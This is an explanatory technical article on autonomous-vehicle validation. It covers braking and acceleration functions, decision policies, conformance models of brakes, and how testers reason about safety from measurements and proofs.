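# Formal definitions of actuation and decision functions in predicting and validating autonomous vehicles

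## How a driving system turns a scene into motion

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that drives with little or no human input. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect data about the road, and its autopilot, the software that drives it, turns those data into steering, throttle and brake commands. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation up to level 5. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes levels 4 and 5 as those where the system is fully responsible, even in an emergency. Because no person is standing by at these levels to correct a bad choice, developers need evidence that the vehicle is safe before they deploy it.

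An autonomous vehicle's behavior depends on its decision function and its actuation functions. The decision function, also called a driving policy or control policy, links what the autopilot perceives to the action it chooses. The actuation functions link a command to the motion that follows, such as the distance the car needs to stop from a given speed. A formal definition of either is a mathematical statement exact enough to calculate with. Some researchers hold that nobody can predict or test these vehicles properly without such definitions. Much of the industry's recent effort, however, goes into autopilots whose decision function is a trained neural network rather than a set of rules written by engineers. Regulators have begun to settle what evidence they will accept. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a United Nations forum approved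 the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with a shared method of validation.

### One cycle of the loop

In one ordinary merge, the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose driving system is under study) rolls towards a yield sign at 5 metres per second. It is 20 metres from the point where its road joins a main road. A van on the main road is 60 metres from the same point and travelling at 22 metres per second, about 80 km/h.

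Let $q_t$ be the state of the ego vehicle at time step $t$ (its position, speed and heading), and $s_t$ the state of everything else, including the van, the road and the sign. The autopilot has no direct access to $s_t$. Its sensors return raw readings $y_t$, which perception software condenses into a perceived state $z_t$, such as "van, 58 metres away, 21 metres per second". The function $\sigma$ combines these two steps, so $z_t = \sigma(q_t, s_t)$.

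*Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017) defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings, the moving elements in them and the relations between them. Only a simulator can represent a scene completely. On a real road, the state a driving system perceives is incomplete, uncertain and partly wrong. For example, a parked lorry might hide the van altogether. As a precaution against hidden vehicles, the model in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) places an imaginary vehicle at the point where the view along the main road ends and has it travel at the speed limit.

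Next comes the decision function $\pi$, which yields a command $u_t = \pi(z_t)$, say "brake at 2 metres per second squared". The actuation function $f$ gives the motion that results, $q_{t+1} = f(q_t, u_t)$. If one step lasts a tenth of a second, the car covers 49 centimetres and slows to 4.8 metres per second. On ice the same command would give a different $f$ and a longer slide. Meanwhile the rest of the world moves too, by a function $g$ with $s_{t+1} = g(q_t, s_t)$; the state $q_t$ appears in it because the van's driver may react to the car. The van is now 57.8 metres from the merge point, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again. Put together, one step of the ego vehicle is

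$$q_{t+1} = f\big(q_t,\ \pi(\sigma(q_t, s_t))\big).$$

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, write the same loop with only two functions, $\pi_e(q,s)$ for the next state of the ego vehicle and $\pi_o(q,s)$ for the next state of its environment. Their $\pi_e$ combines perception, decision and actuation into one function equal to the entire right-hand side above, and their $\pi_o$ is $g$. This suits a tester who observes the system from outside, but it is less useful for diagnosing a failure. If the car ends up in the van's path, $\sigma$ may have missed the van, $\pi$ may have chosen the wrong moment, or $f$ may have delivered less acceleration than the autopilot had planned for.

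The formula simplifies in two ways. First, perception software tracks objects over time, so an accurate $\sigma$ would take past readings as well as present ones. Second, a learned policy may give a probability for each possible command instead of one fixed command per scene. *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on safety evaluation, writes this in the common notation $\pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)$, where $u_t$ is the command, $s_t$ is the state the vehicle observes (written $z_t$ in the merge example), and $\theta$ stands for the numbers set during training.

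Driving is a closed loop in which each action changes the next scene, so errors can compound. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in a policy trained to imitate human drivers, a small deviation carries the car into situations that are rare in the training data, where the policy makes larger errors. Comparing the policy's output frame by frame with a recording of a human drive does not reveal this compounding, because the policy's actions do not change the recording.

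### Modular and end-to-end autopilots

Engineers build the middle of that formula in two main ways. In a modular autopilot, they divide the work among separate components. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual order. Localisation finds the car's position on a map, perception detects and classifies the objects around it and estimates their speeds, and prediction forecasts their paths for the next several seconds. A planner then chooses a course of action, and a controller turns it into commands. This can be written as $u_t = c(p(h(z_t)))$, where $h$ is prediction, $p$ is planning and $c$ is control. Ulbrich's group, drawing on an urban driving project in Braunschweig, also divides the work into layers. Navigation picks the route, guidance decides whether to go ahead of the van, and stabilisation holds the lane and speed.

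This design is attractive because an engineer can inspect what passes between components. If the car pulls out in front of the van, the engineer can tell from the log whether the forecast was wrong or the planner failed to act on a correct one. The connections between components are also the weak point. As Guan and colleagues note, a perception component may do well on detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the planner works from a summary that omits some of the sensor data.

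In an end-to-end autopilot, a trained network $N_\theta$ maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands, in the simplest case $u_t = N_\theta(y_t)$. According to Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, this design has attracted recent interest because it costs less to develop and avoids the defects that arise when separately built modules have to work together. They say the drawback is that its behaviour is harder to explain and less deterministic.

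Early end-to-end systems mapped a camera image directly to a steering angle. Guan and colleagues observe that many current ones keep recognisable internal stages for detecting objects, mapping the road and forecasting motion, but still count as end-to-end because developers train the stages together to improve the final plan. Modular systems also use neural networks, nearly always for perception. For formal definitions, the important difference between the two designs is therefore in $\pi$ more than in the block diagram. Both designs leave $f$ outside the network, because brakes and tyres respond to a command in the same way whatever produced it. A control engineer needs a model of that response for either design. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus (2018), in *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that the model has to adapt to changes in the road and in the vehicle.

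### Specification, oracle, verification and validation

The merge also helps separate five terms that people often confuse. A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable, for instance "the car and the van must never both be within five metres of the merge point". It leaves open what produces the behaviour. Testing means running the system on chosen cases, such as a van at 60 metres and then one at 80, and observing what happens. An oracle is the procedure that decides whether each run passed or failed. For the merge, it could be a short program that reads both positions at every time step. Real oracles also include judgements. The one that Li and colleagues used in 2024, for example, attributes a collision to the vehicle whose front end struck the other.

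In verification, an engineer uses a model of the car to prove that the two vehicles never share the zone, for any van distance and speed the model allows. A test can expose a violation, but passing any number of tests does not prove that violations are impossible.

Validation is the broader task of establishing that the system is fit for its intended use, and it can draw on proof, tests, field data or a mixture. In their software testing textbook, Pezze and Young distinguish meeting users' real needs from conforming to a written specification. For example, a car that waits forever at the yield sign satisfies the specification above but is useless. The term's meaning varies in practice. Li and colleagues think that verifying a complete driving system from a model is virtually impossible because of its complexity and neural components, and conclude that testing is the only remaining means of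 validation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a summary of the draft rules, manufacturers would have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, document a safety case, and keep monitoring vehicles after release.

### The 2024 claim and the wider argument

After testing four open-source autopilots in simulation, Changwen Li, Joseph Sifakis, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang, computer scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, concluded that "A/D functions" need to be clearly defined. Without "precise, mathematically explicit definitions", they write in their 2024 paper, "it is virtually impossible for the autopilot to predict vehicle behavior" and "very difficult to apply rigorous test methods".

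A/D stands for acceleration/deceleration. The three A/D functions, $B(v)$, $AT(v,x)$ and $AV(v,x)$, give a braking distance, the time to cover a distance while accelerating, and the speed reached at the end of that distance. All three are actuation functions, so the sentence does not cover how an autopilot chooses between braking and going. The prediction it refers to is the autopilot's own. Before pulling onto the main road, the autopilot must work out whether it will get there ahead of the van and still be able to stop behind any car in front. Such prediction is described as "virtually impossible", but rigorous testing as only "very difficult". The word "explicit" also needs careful reading, because the team found no published acceleration and braking rates for one of the four autopilots and measured its functions in simulation.

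A wider argument, based on four premises, extends this reasoning to decision functions. Its conclusion is that any guarantee about an autonomous vehicle requires a usable definition of its actuation functions, plus either a decision function or a limit on decisions that can support a proof.

1. Blaming a system for a failure requires knowing that a safe response was physically possible. If a tester starts a car at 20 metres per second with a wall ten metres ahead, the crash tells nobody anything about the autopilot. Li and colleagues accordingly hold a vehicle liable only where a feasible safe policy exists, and in their study of end-to-end autopilots Li and colleagues call a test case "potentially safe" when the ego vehicle could in theory handle it. Testers do get this wrong. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 simulated accidents generated by a tool named AV-Fuzzer, which attributed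 151 of them to the other vehicles. Fault and physical impossibility are different things (a careful driver can often brake for a van that has jumped a red light), but a tester without stopping distances has no means of telling them apart.

2. Predicting a system's response requires knowing how it decides. At the merge, waiting and going may both be within the car's powers. Actuation functions mark out those options and leave the choice open, so two cars with identical brakes and engines can do opposite things in front of the same van. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a simple form that such a choice can take: $\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a Q(s,a)$. Here $Q$ scores the long-term quality of each action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Someone who has $Q$, and the state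 as the car perceives it, can calculate what the car will do.

3. Proving that all of a system's responses are safe requires a decision function, or a limit on decisions, that can be reasoned about. A proof has to cover scenes that nobody has tried. It can work from $\pi$ directly, if $\pi$ is simple enough, or from a boundary that $\pi$ may not cross. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, chose a boundary. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a mathematical model of safe distances and required responses, and they designed it to apply however the autopilot works inside. Not every boundary would serve. They warn of "butterfly effects", in which a harmless-looking action leads much later to an accident that is the car's own fault, and which can put a rule beyond the reach of proof.

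4. A finite set of tests cannot replace that proof unless behaviour between the tested cases is regular. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so there are always gaps. If the car merges safely with the van at 60 metres and again at 80, a pass at 70 follows only on some further assumption. Li and colleagues name two that testers tend to make without stating them. Rationality, in their sense, means that an autopilot which passes a hard case also passes every easier one of the same kind. Determinacy means that if it completes a manoeuvre from one starting state, it would also complete it when started afresh from any state along the way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are blunter about scenario tests and call the arguments for generalising from them "weak at best". A large random sample of drives can still put a bound on how often a car fails, without any assumption of this sort, but such a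 bound does not identify the scenes in which it will fail.

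## Actuation functions and what the vehicle can physically do

Whether a car could have responded safely depends on a few distances and times. A full dynamic model of the car, including its tyres, suspension and drivetrain, would give these values, but building one for every vehicle is laborious. Li and colleagues instead assume that a tester knows three functions for each vehicle, which they consider enough to decide whether a safe manoeuvre exists.

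### Braking distance, time and speed

The braking function $B(v)$ gives the distance the car needs to stop from speed $v$. $AT(v,x)$ gives the time it takes to cover a distance $x$ while accelerating from speed $v$, and $AV(v,x)$ gives its speed at the end of that distance. In the merge example, the car is 20 metres from the main road and moving at 5 m/s. For Apollo, one of the four open-source autopilots in the 2024 tests, $AT(5,20)$ is 2.9 seconds and $AV(5,20)$ is 9.2 m/s. Autoware, another of the four, accelerates at no more than 1 m/s², half of Apollo's limit. It reaches the main road after 3.2 seconds at 7.6 m/s.

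Li and colleagues rely on two properties of these functions, strictness and monotonicity. Strictness means that a stationary car needs no braking distance ($B(0)=0$), and that travelling no distance takes no time ($AT(v,0)=0$) and leaves the speed unchanged ($AV(v,0)=v$). Monotonicity means that $B$ never falls as $v$ rises, that $AT$ never falls as $x$ grows, and that $AV$ never falls as either grows. Testers use both properties constantly. For example, if $B$ is monotonic, there is a single highest speed from which the car can stop within 20 metres, and it can also do so from any lower speed.

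A third property, additivity, holds for some vehicles only. Let $\mathbf{B}(v,v')$ be the distance the car covers while braking from $v$ down to a lower speed $v'$. Braking is additive if

$$B(v) = \mathbf{B}(v,v') + B(v').$$

In words, a car that has slowed to $v'$ part-way through a stop needs the same further distance as a car that starts braking at $v'$. Constant deceleration has this property. A car that slows at a steady rate $b$ covers $(v^2 - v'^2)/(2b)$ while its speed drops from $v$ to $v'$, so $B(v) = v^2/(2b)$, and

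$$\frac{v^2 - v'^2}{2b} + \frac{v'^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

### Why Apollo needs 50 metres

Apollo caps its deceleration at 6 m/s². With $b = 6$, the simple formula gives a stopping distance of 33.3 metres from 20 m/s (72 km/h), but Apollo's actual $B(20)$ is 50.0 metres.

The extra distance comes from how Apollo applies the brakes. Its deceleration rises linearly from zero to a peak, then falls linearly back to zero. The autopilot limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 4 m/s³ as braking builds and 2 m/s³ as it eases. These limits are enough to reconstruct the figure by hand. The deceleration takes 1.5 seconds to reach 6 m/s², during which the car covers 27.75 metres and slows only to 15.5 m/s. The car then brakes at the full rate for just over a second, covering 13.27 metres, and eases off over three seconds, covering another 9 metres, for a total of 50 metres.

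| Speed (m/s) | $v^2/(2b)$ with $b=6$ | Apollo $B(v)$ | $v^2/(2b)$ with $b=5$ | Autoware $B(v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 m | 6.1 m | 2.5 m | 4.8 m |
| 10 | 8.3 m | 17.3 m | 10.0 m | 14.8 m |
| 15 | 18.8 m | 31.7 m | 22.5 m | 29.8 m |
| 20 | 33.3 m | 50.0 m | 40.0 m | 49.8 m |

The simple formula's relative error is largest at low speed. From 5 m/s, Apollo needs nearly three times the stopping distance that the formula gives for its maximum deceleration. Autoware's values fit a deceleration that rises to 5 m/s² over one second and then stays constant, which gives a stopping distance of about $v^2/10 + v/2 - 0.2$ for speeds above 2.5 m/s. The gradual start therefore adds roughly the distance the vehicle would travel in half a second at its original speed.

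It also breaks additivity. Li and colleagues report that Apollo needs a further 20.4 metres to stop when it passes through 15 m/s while braking from 20 m/s (the hand calculation above gives 21.0), but 31.7 metres when it begins braking at 15 m/s. In the stop from 20 m/s, deceleration is already at its peak by the time the car reaches 15 m/s, whereas when braking starts at 15 m/s, it must build up from zero, and the car covers 20 metres during that build-up. Li and colleagues explain that, in general, the braking rate depends on the time since braking began as well as on speed. They found a smaller effect of the same kind in Autoware and in the Carla driving simulator's built-in autopilot.

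| Autopilot | Further distance from 15 m/s, during a stop from 20 m/s | Distance when braking starts at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20.4 m | 31.7 m |
| Autoware | 23.6 m | 29.8 m |
| Carla | 13.8 m | 15.8 m |

Only the fourth autopilot, LGSVL, brakes additively.

This difference can lead a tester to a wrong verdict. Suppose Apollo stops successfully from 20 m/s with 50 metres of room. A tester who assumes determinacy will conclude that it could also stop from 15 m/s with 20.4 metres left. But a car that starts a test in that state cannot stop in time, because it needs 31.7 metres. An autopilot can make a similar mistake. If it checks half-way through a stop whether $B(v)$ fits into the remaining room, it will compare 31.7 metres with 20.4 and raise a false alarm, though the car is on course to stop in time. Both errors come from treating speed as the whole state of a braking car. A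 function $B(v,a)$ that also took the present deceleration $a$ would distinguish the two situations, but it would need a larger table.

### Deriving the functions, or measuring them

Where developers publish how an autopilot accelerates and brakes, a tester can calculate the three functions. Let $b(v,T,t)$ be the deceleration at time $t$ in a stop that starts at speed $v$ and lasts $T$ seconds in all. The speed at time $\tau$ is the starting speed minus everything lost so far, and the stop ends when nothing remains:

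$$v - \int_0^{T} b(v,T,t)\,dt = 0.$$

Solving this gives $T$. Adding up the speed over the whole stop then gives the distance:

$$B(v) = \int_0^{T}\Big(v - \int_0^{\tau} b(v,T,t)\,dt\Big)\,d\tau.$$

The acceleration functions work the same way, with a plus sign. The tester finds the time $T$ at which the distance covered equals $x$. $AT(v,x)$ is that time, and $AV(v,x)$ is the speed at that moment. Li and colleagues obtained the Apollo and Autoware tables this way.

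Carla's autopilot was the only one without published rates. To find its $B(v)$, the team started the car at speed $v$ with an obstacle ahead and moved the obstacle further away with each run. $B(v)$ is the shortest distance at which the car stopped without hitting the obstacle. For the acceleration functions, they put the car on a clear road, set a speed limit above its starting speed, and raised the limit until the car needed exactly the distance $x$ to reach it.

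In their 2025 study of four end-to-end autopilots, Li and colleagues note that these systems, unlike most modular ones, come without explicit acceleration and deceleration functions, so testers have to derive them from measurements. They found $B$ with the same moving obstacle. For $AT$ and $AV$, they let the car accelerate over the distance $x$ and recorded the time and the final speed. Three of the autopilots, InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive, share one set of tables. In each of them, a neural network plans a trajectory and a conventional controller turns it into commands, and all three controllers use the same acceleration and braking settings. In the fourth, MILE, the network issues the commands itself, and the tables differ. MILE needs 1.5 metres to stop from 3 m/s, against 1.0 for the others, and reaches 6.5 m/s over six metres from rest, against 5.4.

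MILE's braking distance is also oddly constant, at 2.4 metres from both 4 and 5 m/s. This is consistent with monotonicity, but the average deceleration rises from 3.3 to 5.2 m/s², which would be hard to guess from a formula. The four autopilots have top speeds of only 4.0 to 6.5 m/s, so the braking tables end at 5 m/s (18 km/h).

The 2024 paper names strictness and monotonicity as assumptions behind measurement by trial. The search for $B$ also relies on rationality, since it assumes that a car that stops for a near obstacle will stop for a more distant one. A single number for $B(v)$ makes sense only if the car behaves the same way every time. To get reproducible results, the team forced Autoware's modules to run in a fixed order, switched off Apollo's multithreading and fixed the random settings of the other two. They could not remove all the variation from the end-to-end systems, because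 Carla can send different sensor data for the same state of the world. They ran each test case five times and counted the verdicts.

A car that stops for an obstacle has to detect it, decide to brake and choose how hard, so the measured $B$ depends on perception and decisions as well as the brakes. The differences between MILE and the other three arise in software, as does Apollo's cap of 6 m/s², which a developer can change. The A/D functions thus describe a vehicle as its autopilot drives it. They are useful for predicting how that particular system will behave, but less so for assigning blame. An autopilot set to brake gently will have a long $B$, and a tester who relies on that $B$ will excuse crashes that the same car could have avoided by braking harder.

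### On the road

In the simulations $B$ depends on speed alone. On a real road it also depends on grip, load, slope and delay, and for steady braking a textbook formula brings them together:

$$B(v) = v\,\delta + \frac{v^2}{2\,\big(\min(F/m,\ \mu g\cos\theta) - g\sin\theta\big)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the delay before the brakes take hold, $F$ the largest force they can apply, $m$ the mass of the car, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\theta$ the downhill angle. The minimum appears because either the brakes or the tyres can limit how hard the car can brake.

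A car that brakes at 6 m/s² on a level, dry road stops from 20 m/s in 33.3 metres. If the brakes are the limit, a load that adds a fifth to the car's mass lowers the deceleration to 5 m/s² and increases the stopping distance to 40 metres. A 5 per cent downhill slope alone increases it to 36 metres. On a wet surface with $\mu = 0.4$, the tyres become the limit and the car needs 51 metres. With all three at once and a delay of 0.14 seconds, it needs 61 metres, nearly double the original distance. An autopilot can look up the slope on a map, but it has no such source for $\mu$ or the condition of its own brakes.

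Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured how much a brake's behavior varies independently of the road. They set a test bench to the inertia that one front brake of a battery-electric car has to slow. In each of eight test cases, they conditioned the brake with 20 gentle stops, then braked once from the equivalent of 100 km/h at 54 bar and recorded pressure and torque for 1.5 seconds. They used the same pressure command, disc and pads each time, but the condition of the disc and pads varied. Some runs followed conditioning above 400°C and others below 200°C. In one run the team sprayed the brake with water during conditioning, and in another they sprayed it during the final stop. For one they wetted the disc and left it to corrode for several days.

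The hydraulic unit took 0.14 seconds to respond to a command. The team then fitted a model to each test case separately, and the best parameters differed widely between cases. A single model fitted jointly to six of the cases had a mean-square error in pressure more than seven times that of any model fitted to one case. They conclude that no single deterministic model is accurate in all the conditions. Using separate models is also impractical, because even a coarse division of temperatures and surface states yields 96 combinations, each of which would need its own data and validation.

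### A model that encloses the measurements

Their way out is to give up the single prediction. The model instead yields a set of possible behaviours, large enough to contain what the real brake does. Let $\mathcal{Y}_k(S_M)$ be the set of outputs that a model $S_M$ can produce at time step $k$ (its reachable set), and $\mathcal{Y}_k(S_T)$ the corresponding set for the real system. The model is reachset-conformant if

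$$\mathcal{Y}_k(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(S_M)$$

for every time step and every test case. If no torque in the model's set is too weak at a given moment, then the real brake is not too weak at that moment either, so a proof about the model carries over to the brake.

To build such a model, engineers start with an ordinary deterministic model, here one that calculates torque as the product of pressure, piston area, disc radius and pad friction. They add uncertainty terms at chosen places in the equations, then solve a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the narrowest ranges of those terms that still enclose every measurement. Lützow and colleagues placed six uncertainty terms in the brake model and calibrated them on six of the eight test cases. Three of the six ranges shrank to zero, and the other three were enough to enclose all the recorded curves, including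 those from the two held-back test cases.

Enclosing past measurements is weaker than the definition, which covers every test case there could be. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) is plain about this: an engineer can check conformance for the samples in hand but cannot prove it in general. What remains is a statistical guarantee. If a new test case comes from the same population as the $n$ recorded ones, the expected probability that the model encloses it is at least

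$$1 - \frac{p}{n+1},$$

where $p$ is the number of fitted parameters. With six ranges and six test cases this comes to one in seven, or 14 per cent. A guarantee of 99 per cent with the same six ranges would take 599 test cases. The team acknowledges that eight are enough to demonstrate the method and far too few for a useful guarantee. Variety matters as much as number. Every run used the same pressure command, so even a thousand more like them would give no guarantee for light braking or for a driver who pumps the pedal.

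A software change can also make an actuation function out of date. When the team doubled one gain in the pressure controller, the brake responded faster and the measured curve fell outside the model's set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They widened the ranges to enclose the new run and did not have to start again. They also proved that connecting conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves conformance. This matters for $B(v)$ because a bench measures torque, and calculating stopping distance from torque requires further models of the tyres and the vehicle. A brake supplier and a tyre supplier could each calibrate a model of their own part, and the car maker could connect the models, though the combined set is usually wider than one calibrated as a whole.

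How closely a model must match the vehicle depends on what one wants to prove. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three grades of conformance. Reachset conformance requires a match at each moment separately, which is enough to prove that a car never enters a forbidden zone. However, it can miss how one moment constrains the next. In the paper's example, a random nudge pushes a pendulum to the left or right, and the pendulum stays on that side for the next step. The reachable set at each step contains both sides, so the two sets don't rule out a jump from one side to the other. Trace conformance excludes the jump by requiring the model to reproduce each output sequence as a whole, and it supports proofs about order and timing. Simulation conformance also requires the internal states to match, so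 they have to be measured.

In practice, each A/D function therefore becomes a band instead of a curve. A cautious autopilot would use the upper edge of $B$ to check whether it can stop, and the upper edge of $AT$ to check whether it will clear the road in time.

### When an actuator fails

An actuation function changes gradually with wear and weather, but abruptly when a steering motor breaks. In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) studied a research car whose four wheels can each steer, drive and brake, with a controller designed to tolerate faults. They argue that simple physical models may not capture how such a car behaves when an actuator is weakened or has failed, so they simulated it. They combined 20 settings of a lane change with 20 sets of faults on 50 stretches of road modelled on the Braunschweig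 ring road, for 20,000 runs at 30 to 50 km/h. Each fault limited a wheel's steering angle, steering rate or torque to some fraction of normal. For every run, they recorded the car's largest sideways deviation from its planned path.

They then trained a neural network on 16,000 of the runs to predict a low and a high value for this deviation. Because a network's own uncertainty estimates are unreliable, they adjusted these intervals with conformal prediction, a statistical method that corrects a predictor using its past errors. On 2,000 further calibration runs, the method measures how far the true deviation fell outside or inside the predicted interval. It then adjusts every interval by the margin that would have captured the desired share of those deviations, say 95 per cent. The method assumes that future cases resemble the calibration runs, but it assumes nothing about how the errors are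 distributed.

On the last 2,000 runs, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 93.7 per cent of the time, and the 99 per cent intervals 99.1 per cent of the time. Half of the 99 per cent intervals were narrower than about 8 centimetres, but a tenth were wider than 42 centimetres.

The choice between a 95 and a 99 per cent bound can determine whether the autopilot may change lanes. In one example, the car is 1.96 metres wide and the lane is 2.78 metres wide, which leaves 41 centimetres on each side. With a steering fault in the front right wheel, the car actually strays 19 centimetres during a lane change at up to 3 m/s². The 95 per cent bound on this deviation is 24 centimetres, so the autopilot may change lanes. The 99 per cent bound is 53 centimetres, so it has to stop behind the obstacle, although the lane change would have succeeded.

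The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so the bound can be unreliable for a particular fault. Schubert and colleagues tabulate 30 combinations of steering condition and acceleration limit. The true deviation exceeds the 95 per cent bound in three of them, all involving one of two faults. In the worst case, the bound is 3 centimetres and the car deviates by 10.

The simulations left out sensor noise and delay, and the predictor works only if the car has correctly diagnosed its own fault. Surprisingly, the deviation was not monotonic. It sometimes shrank as a fault grew worse or a manoeuvre harder, because the controller's optimiser occasionally found a poorer solution to an easier problem. The study concerns sideways error and doesn't give braking distances, but a search for $B(v)$ that stops at the first success would be vulnerable to the same kind of irregularity.

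### Is the acting stage well understood?

In their 2017 paper on RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the acting stage, where a car carries out what it has decided, is already largely understood through control theory. This view has merit, since the core of the brake model fits on one line and integrating a published braking profile takes only undergraduate mathematics. Feedback also compensates for many conditions that the model leaves out. If wet pads make the car slow too little, for example, the controller can brake harder without having to identify the cause.

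Feedback stops helping once the brakes or tyres reach their limit, and a safe distance depends on that limit. The autopilot has to choose its distance before it brakes, so it needs an estimate of how hard the car will be able to brake. The evidence suggests that this is hard to predict. No single model could fit the results from the same disc and pads, and a change to one controller gain took a brake outside the set calibrated for it. The safe distances in RSS also depend on braking rates that somebody has to supply. The 2017 view holds for the form of the equations and for following commands within the car's limits, but not for the numerical values, which have to be measured on the vehicle in question and updated as its parts, its software and the weather change.

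## Decision functions and the senses in which they can be explicit

Measurements of a car's brakes and engine show which options are feasible at the merge, but not whether the car will wait for the van or pull out ahead of it. That depends on the decision function $\pi$, which assigns a command $u$ to each perceived state $z$. Most working planners also keep some memory $m$, such as the manoeuvre under way, so a fuller version is

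$$(u_t,\ m_{t+1}) = \pi(z_t,\ m_t).$$

Because of its memory, a car may respond differently to the same scene depending on what it was doing a moment earlier.

A tester outside the car cannot see $z$, $m$ or $u$. In their study of end-to-end autopilots, Li and colleagues therefore define a function over whole runs. Each test case $tc$ has three parts: the starting state $q_e$ of the ego vehicle, the motion $Q_a(t)$ of a vehicle arriving on the other road, and the motion $Q_f(t)$ of a vehicle in front. The function $cp$ gives the motion of the ego vehicle in response:

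$$cp(tc) = Q_e(t).$$

In the merge example, $q_e$ is a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 5 m/s, $Q_a(t)$ is the van's approach, and $Q_e(t)$ is the car's position and speed at every moment until the run ends. The output is a motion, so $cp$ includes the effects of perception and brakes as well as decisions. Anyone with a simulator can find the values of $cp$ one test case at a time, even for an autopilot whose code is secret. An engineer who has $\pi$ itself, and models of perception and actuation, can also calculate the response to an untested case.

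As written, $cp$ takes the van's entire future as input, information no real autopilot has. If two test cases are identical for the first three seconds, a deterministic autopilot must move identically in both during that time, whatever the van does afterward.

In their 2025 paper on testing methods, Li and colleagues show how a response to a whole run can be built from single steps. Let $s$ be the present state of the surroundings and $S$ the sequence of states that follows. Then

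$$pol(q,\ sS) = q\cdot pol(\pi_e(q,s),\ S),$$

which means: record the present state, take one step, and treat the rest of the run as a new run. An autopilot that works this way is determinate, in the sense that a manoeuvre continues from any point as it would if it started there. Determinism is a different property. A deterministic system has only one possible outcome in a given situation, while a determinate one may choose between waiting and going, as long as it then carries out its choice consistently. Apollo's braking is an example of determinism without determinacy. With multithreading off, it brakes the same way on every run, yet the distance it needs to stop from 15 m/s depends on whether braking has only just begun.

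### Single-valued, set-valued and random functions

A single-valued decision function gives one command for each state. A set-valued one gives a set $\Pi(z)$ of allowed commands, and something else chooses among them. The set-valued form is useful for proofs because if every command in $\Pi(z)$ is safe, safety doesn't depend on which one is chosen.

*Expert System and a Rule Set Development Method for Urban Behaviour Planning* (Bouchard, 2020) describes a planner that is set-valued in its first stage but single-valued overall. Its rules run in parallel on a simplified description of the scene, and each rule that matches proposes one of seven manoeuvres, from keeping to a target speed up to an emergency stop. The planner then uses a precedence table to select the proposal with the highest priority, and a further set of rules to determine the restrictions on it. If one rule proposes keeping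 speed and another proposes yielding, the car yields, because keeping speed ranks lowest.

A random decision function gives each command a probability. The built-in autopilots of the Carla and LGSVL simulators are random in this sense because they draw some driving parameters from fixed intervals. A random function can still be precise, since its author can write down the exact probabilities. But one successful test is weak evidence that such a function is safe, because a car that merges safely only nine times in ten would usually pass.

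A set-valued decision function and a specification both assign a set of actions to each scene $z$. The decision function's set $\Pi(z)$ contains the actions the car might actually take, while the specification's set $S(z)$ contains the acceptable ones. For rules about single moments, the car meets its specification if $\Pi(z) \subseteq S(z)$ for every $z$. This check is useful only if the decision function and the specification are developed separately. If an engineer forgets about cyclists when writing the decision rules and then copies those rules into the specification, the check will pass despite the omission.

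The choice of property matters as much as its independence. *Formally Modeling Autonomous Vehicles in LNT for Simulation and Testing* (Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues, 2022) presents an 881-line model of a car with a radar, a satellite positioning unit, a component that plans routes around obstacles and another that carries them out. For a map of 22 streets and two moving obstacles, the team's software took about a minute on a laptop to list all 59,781 states the model could reach. The team wrote the properties to check in a separate logical language. One property states that every run ends with the car arriving, a collision, or the obstacles finishing their moves. This is a sensible check that the model doesn't get stuck, but a car that crashed on every trip would satisfy it.

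### Five senses of "explicit"

When people call for explicit decision functions, they may be asking for any of five things. A description of a decision function can be:

- mathematically defined, so that it fixes an exact output, set of outputs or probability for every input;
- disclosed to the assessor, whether that is a regulator, an outside tester or the company's own safety team;
- readable, so that a person can follow why a particular scene leads to a particular action;
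- tractable for proof, so that someone can establish a property for a whole range of inputs without trying them one by one;
- accompanied by a statement of what the function should do, against which an assessor can compare it.

These senses of "explicit" apply to the description of a function more than to the function itself. An engineer could write "brake if the gap is shorter than the stopping distance" in one line, and could in principle train a network that gives the same answer in every case. The car would drive identically with either, but only the one-line rule would be easy to read.

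In 2024, Li, Sifakis and their co-authors demanded mathematical definitions for acceleration and braking. For a decision function, a mathematical definition may not be enough to satisfy an assessor. A neural network with published weights is disclosed, and it is mathematically defined because multiplying and adding the weights in the prescribed order gives an exact output for any input. But an assessor could work through the arithmetic for a single camera image and still not know why the car pulled out, since no individual weight represents a van or giving way.

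Proving properties of such a network is also difficult, although analysis methods can establish some, mostly for small networks. The weights come without a statement of what the network is supposed to do. Training by imitation uses recordings of what human drivers did, including their mistakes, so it does not specify what a driver ought to do.

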